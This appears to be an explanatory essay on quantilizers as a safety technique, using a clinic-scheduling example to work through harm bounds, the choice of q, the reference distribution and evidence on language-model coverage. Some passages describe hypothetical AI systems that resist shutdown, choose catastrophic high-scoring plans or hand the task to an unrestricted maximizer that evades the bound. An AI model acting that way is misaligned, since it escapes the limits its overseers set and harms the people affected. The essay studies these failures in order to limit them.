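The paper calls the set of rearrangements of a utility function its orbit. A claim about "most" utility functions means that within every orbit, at least as many rearrangements make the agent favor the larger set of outcomes as make it favor the smaller one, and often several times as many. This result holds when the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that whenever it favors the smaller set, rearranging the utilities can make it favor the larger one. The count gives every rearrangement equal weight, including goals that nobody would write down, so it isn't the probability that a particular system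 will seek power.

A human-weighted distribution can break the argument. Suppose the three outcomes are switching off when asked, staying on to do one task, and staying on to do another. Suppose also that a person whose employer told her to stop work would stop 98% of the time and carry on with each task 1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer is least likely to switch off when U ranks both ways of staying on above switching off. Their combined probability then rises from 2% to 20%, so the quantilizer switches off at least 80% of the time under all six rearrangements. The paper's own example of a decision-maker that isn't retargetable is a stubborn one that makes the same choice whatever its parameters are, and this quantilizer comes close to that.

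With q = 0.01, the human weighting no longer provides this protection. Whichever outcome ranks first fills the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer stays on in four cases out of six, just as a maximizer would. The weighting helps only when the probability of the power-seeking actions is much lower than q.

In some jobs, people may often seek power. They save money, build alliances, angle for promotion and fight dismissal, sometimes for good reasons. If a human in the given context would try to gain control 10% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do it every time, provided those actions scored highest. The theorem neither shows that a human-weighted quantilizer will tend to seek power nor gives evidence that it won't. Whether it does depends on how often people in that context seek power and how highly U scores those actions.

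Designers could also replace both distributions with one that gives more probability to actions with small side effects. This needs no model of a person, so it avoids the problem of a predictor that is too good. But it needs a reliable measure of side effects. If the measure leaves out some kind of damage, the reference distribution won't give less probability to actions for causing it.

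## How far the expected harm is limited, and on what assumptions

In the clinic, the assistant with q = 0.2 had an expected hidden cost of 10, five times the manager's. Five times is also the worst it could have done, wherever the hidden costs had fallen. The proof takes three lines:

1. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.
2. Hidden cost is never negative, so Q(a) × c(a) ≤ γ(a) × c(a)/q.
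3. Adding this up over all the actions, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most the human's divided by q.

In MIRI's two examples, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. A quantilizer doesn't always reach its limit. The manager's expected hidden harm is 2, so the limit at q = 0.005 is 400, but the most harm the assistant can do, by striking patients off every time, is 200.

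The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. But it applies to the average harm, so the assistant may still strike patients off on any particular day. The proof also covers only a single choice, and it assumes that the choice is drawn from the manager's true distribution rather than from an imperfect model of her.

The same kind of limit applies to benefits. No score in the clinic is below zero, so the proof also works with U in place of c, and the assistant's expected U can't exceed the manager's expected U divided by q. At q = 0.2 that ceiling is 80, and the assistant gets only 31. A quantilizer that must reach an expected U a hundred times a person's needs a q of 0.01 or less, so its designers have to accept a limit on expected harm at least a hundred times the person's.

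### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers require that expected hidden harm be at most 1/q times the human's, whatever the hidden harms turn out to be. Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U of all the strategies that meet this requirement.

In the argument, an adversary sees the strategy and then assigns a hidden cost to each action. The only restriction is that the manager's expected hidden cost must equal a fixed amount, say 2. An action that she takes with probability γ(a) can then have a cost of up to 2/γ(a), so rare actions can have very large hidden costs. If the strategy makes some action t times as likely as it was for her, the adversary can put the whole cost on that action and make the strategy's expected cost 2t. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 2/q, the strategy must therefore make no action more than 1/q times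 as likely as it was for her.

A quantilizer gets the most U possible under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%.

An assistant that always sends patients to the neighbouring clinic gets a U of 35, higher than the 31 expected from the quantilizer with q = 0.2. But it makes an action with a base probability of 0.10 ten times as likely, so the adversary can give that action a hidden harm of 20, which leaves a guaranteed value of 15. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is 31 − 10 = 21. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same worst-case harm as the assistant, 20, but a higher expected U of 40.5.

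Any agent that always picks one action has this weakness. Carey points out that this includes agents that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to a human, since they usually settle on a single action too. If the actions form a continuum, such as every possible force on a robot's joint, each exact action has a probability of zero, and the potential loss has no limit. The quantilizer avoids depending on a single action in the ranking by drawing at random.

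Quantilizing is the best choice only when the designers know nothing about the hidden costs beyond the manager's average. The theorem doesn't show that it is best for the actual clinic, where using the neighbouring clinic has no hidden cost. Always using the neighbouring clinic would have been worth 35, compared with 21 for the quantilizer.

Designers who know more can do better. *AISC team report*, by a group that studied softer alternatives to maximizing in 2023, notes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility should simply maximize its expected value. But the answer can depend heavily on the agent's initial beliefs. For example, the designers might think there is a small chance that the neighbouring clinic is dangerous, with a hidden harm of 10,000. If the chance is 0.1%, the option's expected value is 35 − 10 = 25, which beats evening appointments. If the chance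 is 1%, the expected value is −65. Few designers could tell those two probabilities apart, which is a decent reason to want a rule that doesn't use them.

One can still fairly object that no adversary exists. One defense is that searching for high scores also means searching for large errors, which is a bit like what an adversary would do. This is convincing for a maximizer, but a quantilizer with q = 0.2 searches much less hard, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic for it.

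A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's paper, since plenty of other methods keep a system close to a trusted one. The commenter adds that some of those methods are also optimal under other measures of closeness. Taylor's theorem therefore favors quantilizers for designers who want to limit the largest ratio between an action's probability under the new system and its probability under the trusted one. This is the right measure to use if all the harm might come from one action.

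### The score as an unreliable estimate

Taylor's 2016 post also interprets the theorem as a defense against Goodhart's law. The true value of an action is V = U − c. The designers treat U as an estimate of V and know only that it is off by at most k on average across the human's actions. They want the strategy with the highest guaranteed V.

An adversary with a limited amount of error to hand out would never waste any on making U too low. All of it goes into overestimates, which work exactly like hidden costs, and the problem becomes the one Taylor had already solved. The solution is a quantilizer whose q depends on k. Its guaranteed value is:

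expected V ≥ expected U − k/q

If even the best q leaves this below zero, the designers should have the system do nothing.

This version doesn't need the premise that hidden cost is never negative, but it requires more accuracy. The formula uses the average size of the errors, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, so a designer who knows only the net error can't apply it. If U overrates evening appointments by 10 and underrates reminder calls by 10, the average error is 0.40 × 10 + 0.30 × 10 = 7, although the net overestimate is only 1.

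### When the score leaves out benefits too

Carey works out what happens in that harder case. He assumes that the net hidden cost of the human's behavior is at most k on average, which amounts to saying that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. He then varies what the hidden term can be for a single action. For the clinic, with k = 2, the guaranteed values of U minus hidden cost are:

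| What U can leave out | Imitator | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | 14 | 21 | none |
| Harms of any size, benefits up to 5 | 14 | 1 | none |
| Harms up to 40, benefits of any size | 14 | −9 | 60 |
| Harms and benefits of any size | 14 | none | none |

Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there are no hidden benefits. Carey extends this to hidden benefits of at most m, which lower the guarantee by a further m(1 − q)/q. For m = 5 and q = 0.2 the drop is 20, which is severe for such a modest hidden benefit. The adversary causes it by giving every action except striking off a hidden benefit of 5, which lets the harm from striking off rise from 200 to 695 without changing the manager's average. Quantilizing is still the best approach here, but only with a much larger q. At q = 0.81, where the assistant only rules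 out doing nothing, the guarantee is about 16.1.

If hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit doesn't, the maximizer can lose at most 40, so it is guaranteed at least 100 − 40 = 60. The quantilizer can lose the same 40 from a lower score. If the limit on harm were 90, the maximizer's guarantee would be only 10, and the imitator's 14 would be the best available. Carey concludes that either maximizing or imitating is best in this setting. He slightly overstates his theorem, writing that no strategy's guarantee can exceed either of theirs. His proof shows only that it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is enough to support his conclusion.

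When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, imitating the human is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the human does and another less often. Suppose reminder calls find patients who have become seriously ill, a hidden benefit of 1,000, while the journey to the neighbouring clinic does a hidden harm of 3,000. These balance for the manager, since 0.30 × 1,000 = 0.10 × 3,000. The assistant with q = 0.2 makes no reminder calls and sends patients away half the time, for an expected hidden harm of 1,500. Multiplying both the benefit and the harm by a million leaves the manager's average at zero but makes the assistant's expected harm a million times larger.

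MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could happen because small actions have long chains of consequences. For example, leaving the house a minute later might eventually do a great deal of good or harm, and a powerful enough system might be able to predict which. The good and bad effects of a person's ordinary actions roughly cancel, but a quantilizer could keep most of the bad effects while losing the good ones.

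Carey thinks that an autonomous system with a fully general task faces unlimited harms and unlimited benefits, so only imitation has a guarantee. He thinks a quantilizer might suit a narrower task if doing a few times better than a person is enough, U or the demonstrations contain everything important, and the system won't crowd out some rare and enormous unseen good. Shortening a waiting list could qualify, provided that nobody's life depends on the reminder calls.

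### When the human might cause a disaster

The limit is a multiple of the human's own expected hidden cost, so it is useful only if that cost is small. Even a very unlikely disaster can make that cost huge. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the manager does something with a hidden cost of a billion, such as disabling a hospital network. That raises her expected hidden cost from 2 to 1,002, and the limit at q = 0.2 from 10 to 5,010. The theorem still holds, but the limit is too high to be useful for a clinic whose scores run from 0 to 100.

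The probability of the disaster is still at most five in a million, which someone who already accepts the manager's risk might also accept. But if the possible loss is large enough, they may not accept five times that risk. The imitator has the same problem, since its expected hidden cost is also 1,002.

A comment on Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the guarantee fails unless the hidden harm from each action has an upper limit. Strictly, only the average harm from the human's actions needs a limit. But the comment seems right in practice, because designers who can't say how harmful the worst action is will struggle to say how harmful the average is.

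Even long records of past behavior may not show that a harmful action is rare enough to keep the expected hidden cost low. If the designers have records of 10,000 of the manager's decisions and she never deleted the queue, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that she deletes it less than about 3 times in 10,000. Deletion has a hidden cost of 100,000, so it could still add 30 to her expected hidden cost, which is more than her entire expected U of 16. To be equally confident that it adds less than 0.2, the designers would need about 1.5 million decisions without a deletion. They will probably have to rely instead on a general judgment that clinic managers don't do such things, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the theorem.

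### Choosing q

In the clinic, U minus hidden cost is highest at q = 0.11, where it is about 21.8. It falls slowly as q rises, reaching 20.4 at q = 0.51, and falls quickly as q shrinks. Below about q = 0.07, the patients would be better off with the manager.

To find the best q, you go down the ranking and add actions as long as the next one's score is higher than the guaranteed value so far. Once striking off and the neighbouring clinic are included, the guaranteed value is (4.4 − 2)/0.11, or about 21.8, where 4.4 is the U that those two actions contribute to the manager's average. Evening appointments score only 20, so adding them would lower the guarantee. If all the scores were the same, you would add every action, and imitation would be best.

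But the rule uses k, the manager's expected hidden cost, and the designers can only guess at it. The manager's true figure is 2, so the effects of a wrong guess are:

| Guess at k | Best q for that guess | Value the designers expect to be guaranteed | Actual U minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 40 | −110 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 16.5 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 7.4 | 17.3 |

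If the designers guess five times too high, the clinic loses about a fifth of the benefit. If they guess four times too low, the assistant always strikes patients off, while they believe they have a guarantee of 40. They should therefore err well on the side of a high k and a large q. The difference in harm between the two mistakes depends on the clinic's numbers, but an underestimate is always more dangerous because only an underestimate invalidates the guarantee.

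Stuart Armstrong has described how the actions must be distributed for any q to work. Most have mediocre scores and little hidden harm, fewer have good scores and still little harm, and a very small fraction have the best scores and terrible harm. A moderate q then includes mainly actions with good scores and little harm. If q is too large, mediocre actions far outnumber these, and if it is too small, only the terrible ones are left. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no small q helps, and the problem is U itself. The designers can examine how the scores are distributed, but not the harm, so they can't tell which case applies.

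Armstrong also considered keeping every action whose score is within some percentage of the best score, regardless of the actions' total probability. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only the harmful actions at the top of the ranking. In the clinic, keeping actions within 10% of the top score would mean always striking patients off.

His more promising suggestion is to make sure that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. If the task is to make one paperclip, with no credit for more and the necessary tools within reach, many harmless plans should get the maximum score. The clinic could cap U at 35. The options of striking patients off and using the neighbouring clinic would then tie for first place. If the quantilizer divides ties in proportion to the manager's probabilities, it strikes patients off about 9% of the time at q = 0.11 and at every smaller q, so choosing too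 small a q would no longer do any damage. This depends on people being able to tell in advance that a safe plan will reach the cap, which seems easy for a paperclip and hard for a cure for cancer.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes deriving q from how reliable the score is known to be. When a model learns a score from examples, statistical theory can sometimes limit its average error on new cases from the same source. That limit would serve as k. The agent would then optimize hard where its score is reliable and less in unfamiliar situations. A derived q also gives designers a reason not to keep lowering it in small steps that each seem to do little harm. But average error is hard to measure when one case in a million accounts for most of it, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters.

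*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a simple formula for how selective an agent should be when its designers know how unreliable the score is. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each displaying a reward from 0 to 1, and some of the displayed rewards are wrong. It wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those displaying at least some threshold, and stays there. If a fraction f of the states display the wrong reward, the best threshold is 1 − √f, which is 0.9 when f is 1% and 0.8 when f is 4%. The agent's average loss approaches zero as f does. The clinic can't use this formula, because nobody knows its f and its losses aren't limited to 1.

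Similar results for other kinds of systems also depend on something the proof doesn't provide. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that if a score's error stays within some known function of a system's distance from its starting point, then limiting that distance limits how much the score can overestimate. The paper leaves finding the function for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. For a quantilizer, the function can be derived mathematically as k/q, but the designers still have to find k.

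### Why the quantilizer keeps the very top

If the highest-scoring actions are the most suspect, keeping them seems odd. A quantilizer could discard the top 1% as well as the bottom 80%, or always take the action at the 99th percentile.

Without further assumptions, discarding the top-ranked actions weakens the guarantee. Suppose the clinic's assistant drops striking off, the top 1%, and draws from the next 20% of the manager's probability. It then chooses the neighbouring clinic and evening appointments half the time each, so the expected U is 27.5. The cap is still 5, so the adversary can move the hidden harm to the neighbouring clinic, and the worst-case expected harm is still 10. The guaranteed value therefore falls from 21 to 17.5. Always taking the action at one fixed percentile gives an even weaker guarantee, because the adversary can put all the harm on that action.

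In the clinic as described, though, cutting off the top would stop the assistant from ever striking patients off, and its actual value would be 27.5 instead of 21. Designers often have reason to expect the most harmful action to score highest, as it does here.

If they can say how the error grows with U, leaving out the highest-scoring actions can be optimal. Suppose they know that the error is never more than U²/50. Striking off might then be worth as little as 90 − 162 = −72, the neighbouring clinic 10.5, evening appointments 12 and reminder calls about 9. Evening appointments have the best guarantee, although two of the manager's possible actions score higher on U. This result depends on the assumed limit. If it were U²/100, the neighbouring clinic would have a better guarantee than evening appointments, about 23 compared with 16.

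Another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* doubts that aiming for a lower band would help much in practice, because they expect bad actions there too in most cases. The top of the ranking may also contain the rare brilliant idea that made the search worthwhile. Excluding the top seems most sensible for routine tasks, where an action at the 95th percentile is good enough and the designers can't think of an honest way to do much better.

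### Targeted impact

Since the cap limits benefits as well as harms, more useful quantilizers tend to be more dangerous. Taylor's paper proposes a variant, "targeted impact," meant to weaken this link. According to MIRI, designers would require the quantilizer to have low impact only in a restricted domain that they specify. They might then get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm.

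It is unclear where the improvement comes from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn says he couldn't follow the argument. The condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact looked to him identical to the one for ordinary quantilizers, so the two seemed to produce the same algorithm. He suspected he was missing something and asked readers to explain.

The designers could give a better assurance without changing the algorithm. If they had separate grounds for thinking that the clinic's assistant could do serious harm only through the patient database, they would need to limit its impact only there, and could welcome large effects on the appointment schedule. The better assurance would come from their knowledge of the clinic, since the quantilizer would still choose actions in the same way.

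## Why the choice depends on which actions have any probability

The clinic's assistant never deletes the queue, because the manager's distribution gives deletion a probability of zero. The actions with a probability above zero are the distribution's support, and hers contains the other five. Multiplying zero by 1/q still gives zero, so the assistant wouldn't delete the queue at any q, even if deletion scored 100 billion.

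That definition doesn't work when actions vary continuously. Suppose the manager also chooses how long appointments last, with every length from 10 to 20 minutes equally likely. There are infinitely many lengths in that range, so each exact length has a probability of zero, and the support would be empty. Mathematicians use a density instead, which here gives the probability per minute. It is 0.1 between 10 and 20 minutes and zero elsewhere, so the chance of a length between 12 and 15 minutes is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A length is in the support if every range around it, however narrow, has a probability above zero. The support is therefore all lengths from 10 to 20 minutes.

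Suppose U is higher for shorter appointments because the clinic can fit in more of them. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer draws a length between 10 and 12 minutes. The density there rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the cap of 1/q now applies to the density. With q = 0.01, it draws a length between 10 minutes and 10 minutes 6 seconds. As q falls toward zero, the length approaches 10 minutes, the best in the support, whereas a maximizer would schedule appointments of a few seconds.

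One exception works in the designers' favor. If a bug in U gave a score of a billion to appointments of exactly 13 minutes and to no others, the quantilizer would still have no chance of choosing exactly 13 minutes, because any single exact length has zero probability.

### Why leaving the support removes the guarantee

The limit on expected harm depends on the human's average hidden cost, k. An action she never takes adds nothing to that average, however harmful it would be.

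Imagine an assistant that copies the manager exactly, except that one time in a million it deletes the queue. If deletion has a hidden cost of 100,000, this adds only 0.1 to the expected hidden cost. But the designers don't know that figure, and they can't learn it from the manager's behavior because she never deletes the queue. If the hidden cost were 100 trillion, her average would still be 2, but the assistant's expected hidden cost would rise by 100 million. Carey states the general result as part of a theorem. If a strategy gives any probability to an action outside the support, then some assignment of hidden costs fits the human's average and makes the strategy's expected loss as large as you like.

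People avoid some actions because they know they are terrible, so the fact that nobody takes an action can be weak evidence that it is harmful. But the manager may never have deleted the queue simply because she doesn't have the password. She has also never worked out a perfect timetable for 3,000 patients, which would probably be harmless. Designers may have other evidence about these actions, such as a trial on a copy of the database or a known limit on how much damage the system can do. Their assurance then comes from that evidence rather than from q.

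### Impossible and improbable actions

A quantilizer gives very different protection against actions a human would never take and actions she would almost never take. It draws an action of probability p with probability at most p/q. For large values of q that is tiny, but it keeps growing as q shrinks. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a million and ranks first:

| q | Limit on expected harm, as a multiple of the human's | Chance of the one-in-a-million action | Chance of an action outside the support |
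|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0005% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.000002 | 500,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

Designers might choose a q as low as 0.000002 for a task so hard that the solution is about as rare as the disaster, though nobody would do so to shorten a waiting list. Suppose a team of biologists would propose a real cure for some cancer one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10,000 tries, so the designers would be under pressure to lower q. Suppose also that one time in ten million the team would propose a plan that lowers the cancer rate by killing the patients some other way, and that this plan scores slightly higher than the cure. At q = 0.000002, the quantilizer picks the cure half the time and the lethal plan 5% of the time. At q = 0.000001, the figures are 90% and 10%, and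 at q = 0.0000001 it picks the lethal plan every time.

Every action in this example is in the support, meaning a human has some chance of taking it, so staying inside the support isn't enough for safety. The support only determines which action a quantilizer approaches as q shrinks. That is the highest-scoring action a human might conceivably take, which can be dreadful.

Designers could give zero probability to anything a human would do less than once in 10,000 times. That would remove the lethal plan at every q, but it would also remove the cure. Which actions were removed would also depend on how finely the designers describe them. An ordinary letter to patients could have a million possible wordings, each below the threshold.

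### The comparison with a maximizer that has few bits

One argument against quantilizers is that they are nearly the same as maximizers with a limit on how much they can output. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ options. On this argument, a quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a maximizer whose whole plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. That limit is about 2.3 bits at q = 0.2 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. If that is right, and short outputs don't make a superintelligent maximizer safe, then quantilizing doesn't either.

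The quantilizer might do at least as well. Suppose the reference distribution favors plans with short descriptions, so that an n-bit plan has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. The best n-bit plan then fills roughly the top 1 in 2ⁿ of the distribution by itself, unless better plans take its place.

To see why the maximizer might do at least as well, suppose a computer program generates a long numbered list of plans by drawing from the reference distribution. The maximizer only has to output a number from the list. With q = 0.01, it needs a plan in the top 1%. The chance that at least one plan qualifies is about 72% among the first 128 and over 99.99% among the first 1,024. Picking one of 128 plans takes 7 bits and picking one of 1,024 takes 10, so a few extra bits are enough.

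The first half of this argument doesn't work for an arbitrary human distribution, because a short description can refer to something no human would do. Three bits are enough to number all six of the clinic's actions, so a maximizer with three bits deletes the queue. The matching quantilizer, with q = 1/8, uses the neighbouring clinic 80% of the time, offers evening appointments 12% of the time, strikes patients off 8% of the time, and never deletes the queue.

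The argument works if the actions the manager takes most often have short codes. If an action of probability p has a code of log₂(1/p) bits, evening appointments take 1.3 bits, the neighbouring clinic 3.3 and striking off 6.6, while deletion, with probability zero, has no code. A maximizer limited to 6.6 bits would then strike patients off, as the quantilizer does at q = 0.01. But this code contains the whole reference distribution, so limiting a system's output in that code is a much stronger restriction than limiting the number of characters it can type.

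A maximizer with a fixed list of 1,024 plans picks the highest-scoring one every time, even if that plan is a disaster. A quantilizer makes a new random draw each time, so its probability of choosing any plan is still at most 1/q times that plan's base probability.

The argument shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to safety, not that quantilizers are useless. A q of 0.000002 corresponds to about 19 bits, less than three typed characters, yet it lets a one-in-a-million action happen half the time.

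### Handing the job to a maximizer

The worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer is a case of the same problem. MIRI's reply depends on such delegation being "bizarre" under the reference distribution, which presumably means improbable rather than impossible. If so, the reply shows only that the quantilizer would delegate with probability at most p/q, where p is the probability that a human in the same context would delegate.

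Suppose the clinic's manager has a 1 in 100,000 chance of installing software that pursues the same score without restrictions, and that this software would then delete the queue. Installing it would score about 100, more than any other action she might take. The assistant would install it 5 times in 100,000 with q = 0.2, 1% of the time with q = 0.001, and every time with q = 0.00001.

The manager still never deletes the queue herself, but the assistant can now cause its deletion. The support restricts only the assistant's own actions, not their consequences, and q doesn't restrict what the software does once the assistant has installed it. The theorem still holds, because the hidden cost of installing the software includes the damage the software does. Including that damage raises the manager's expected hidden cost from 2 to 3, and the limit at q = 0.2 from 10 to 15. But the designers would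 need to have thought of the damage when they estimated her hidden cost.

For a software engineer at a trading firm, p might be 5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 could then build a maximizer every time. If the designers describe her actions in detail, the ranking will also favor the most powerful programs she might write. MIRI's reply may also weaken over time for people in other jobs, since handing a task to a powerful program becomes less bizarre as more people do it.

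### Solutions no human would produce

The support excludes very good actions as well as terrible ones. The perfect timetable for 3,000 patients might clear the waiting list without inconveniencing anyone, but if the manager could never work it out, the quantilizer won't choose it at any value of q. A quantilizer can find the best action a human might take, even rarely, and make it far more common, but it can't find a better one.

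The designers could imagine the manager with an excellent scheduling program. That would give the timetable a nonzero probability, but it would also make her more likely to hand the whole job to an optimizer.

The size of this drawback depends on how often good solutions appear in the reference distribution. That frequency is very hard to measure for a single human, but researchers can estimate it for a language model by drawing thousands of answers to the same question and counting the correct ones.

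### Whether language models give good solutions any probability

A language model's support, in the strict sense, is nearly useless as a boundary. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the usual last step of the calculation gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability above zero. The support therefore includes every finite text that the generation rules allow, even texts no human would write. But many correct answers are so improbable that nobody would ever see them in practice, so it is more useful to ask how probable an answer is than whether it is in the support.

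*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of how well a model covers the answers from a distribution that does the task well. The coverage profile at N is the probability that an answer drawn from the good distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model, so a low value means good coverage. If a question has one right answer and the good distribution always gives it, the model covers that question at N when it gives the right answer a probability above 1/N.

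Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. Their proof assumes that the score measures success at the task, so it doesn't show that a system with a faulty U would pick the right answer. They also assume that the training data covers the task, and doubt that the model could succeed otherwise. Even then, a model that predicts its data better on average may be less likely to produce rare good answers. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' overall match to the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

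The best-known evidence on real models comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and then train it to make the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches a model anything new. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

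Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation for the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution, but note that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found that for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is even less plausible for their programming problems, where the code had to pass a set of tests.

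If a base model can already produce a solution, a quantilizer could find it without further training. But a solution that turns up about once in 1,000 attempts has a probability of about 0.001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would produce it at most 0.5% of the time. For the quantilizer to produce it half the time, the designers would need q = 0.002, and the limit on expected harm would then be 500 times the expected harm of the reference distribution.

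This problem is much worse on some tasks than on others. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that a base model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and its trained version on 96%, and both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. If the base model had that 12% chance on each puzzle, a quantilizer that ranked answers correctly would be right every time with q as high as 0.12. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, the base model solved 4% on the first attempt and only 40% within 1,024. For most of those puzzles, the right answer probably had a probability below about 0.3%.

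In reply to Yue and colleagues, other researchers have mostly argued that training can add new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline at k = 256 to overtraining, which would lower the figure whether or not the model had learned anything. The study tracked individual problems and found that some unsolvable ones became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) gives clearer evidence. A base model that could read images never solved mazes of at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

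Wu and colleagues also found some gains, but more losses. In one comparison, the trained model solved 48 questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 175 that the trained model didn't, with thousands of attempts at most of the mathematics questions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training narrows a model's range at first and widens it if training continues long enough. That could reconcile the results, but in one of Wu and colleagues' training runs, coverage of two benchmarks rose partway through and then fell, ending below where it began.

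For a quantilizer, what the gains from training imply about the base model matters more than who is right about training. A quantilizer only changes how often existing answers appear, without learning anything. If a base model fails a maze 512 times and then learns to solve it through training, a quantilizer using the original model could not practically have produced the solution. This seems most likely to happen when a problem requires combining skills in a new way. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model could learn to chain three to five sub-problems if its earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that, even after training, accuracy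 stayed near zero in most settings on mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

Sometimes only the beginning of a solution is improbable. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to start on alternative solutions, but didn't damage their ability to finish them. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into a model's own failed attempts, the model reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. A whole solution can't be more probable than its first step, so an unlikely opening makes the whole solution unlikely, even if the model could easily finish it. A designer could supply the opening in the prompt, but a rare prompt weakens the quantilizer's guarantee.

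These results give designers a reason to quantilize a base model instead of one trained with reinforcement learning. The base model often has better coverage, and it hasn't been through a round of selection. In the graph-coloring example, training made correct answers eight times as likely on average, and it might have done the same for harmful answers that earned a reward. A q chosen after training would limit only the quantilizer's own selection, not the selection that training had already done.

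Designers can also add missing solutions directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning stops improving on the hardest problems because, when every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. In each of three rounds, they gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the models' ability, then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

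A quantilizer could draw on a model extended in this way, but the reference distribution would then include the teacher's behavior. If the teacher is a human expert, the argument for trusting the distribution is much the same as before. If the teacher is a more capable AI system, the new solutions may be ones no human would produce, and the record of human behavior provides no evidence about their hidden harms.

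## Ways to approximate a quantilizer, and how they have performed

The clinic's assistant can rank every action because there are only six. Most real choices involve far too many actions to rank. If an assistant writes 100-word plans from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and it would have to score all of them to find the exact top fifth.

People therefore approximate quantilizers with shortcuts. They can draw a limited number of actions and rank only those, train a model to imitate the best human examples, or train a model to score well while penalizing it for departing from human behavior. The clinic calculations below still assume a perfect model of the manager.

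### Ranking a sample

Nobody can list all of a language model's possible answers, but anyone can ask it for another one, and likelier answers come up more often. That suggests a simple procedure:

1. Draw N actions from the reference distribution.
2. Score each one with U.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction q of them.
4. Pick one of those at random.

With N = 100 and q = 0.2, the assistant picks at random from the best 20 of 100 draws. It doesn't need to know any action's probability, because a likely action appears in the sample more often.

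The cap of 1/q still holds with this shortcut. An action with probability γ(a) appears Nγ(a) times in the sample on average, and the ranking can only remove copies of it. The assistant then picks at random from the qN actions that remain, so its chance of picking that action is at most Nγ(a)/(qN) = γ(a)/q. This is true for any sample size N that makes qN a whole number. A small sample makes the assistant less useful but doesn't weaken the limit on expected harm.

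Best-of-n is the simplest version, since it keeps only the top-scoring of n draws. Each draw has probability γ(a) of being action a, and the chosen action must be one of the n draws, so the probability of choosing a is at most nγ(a). If hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the human's.

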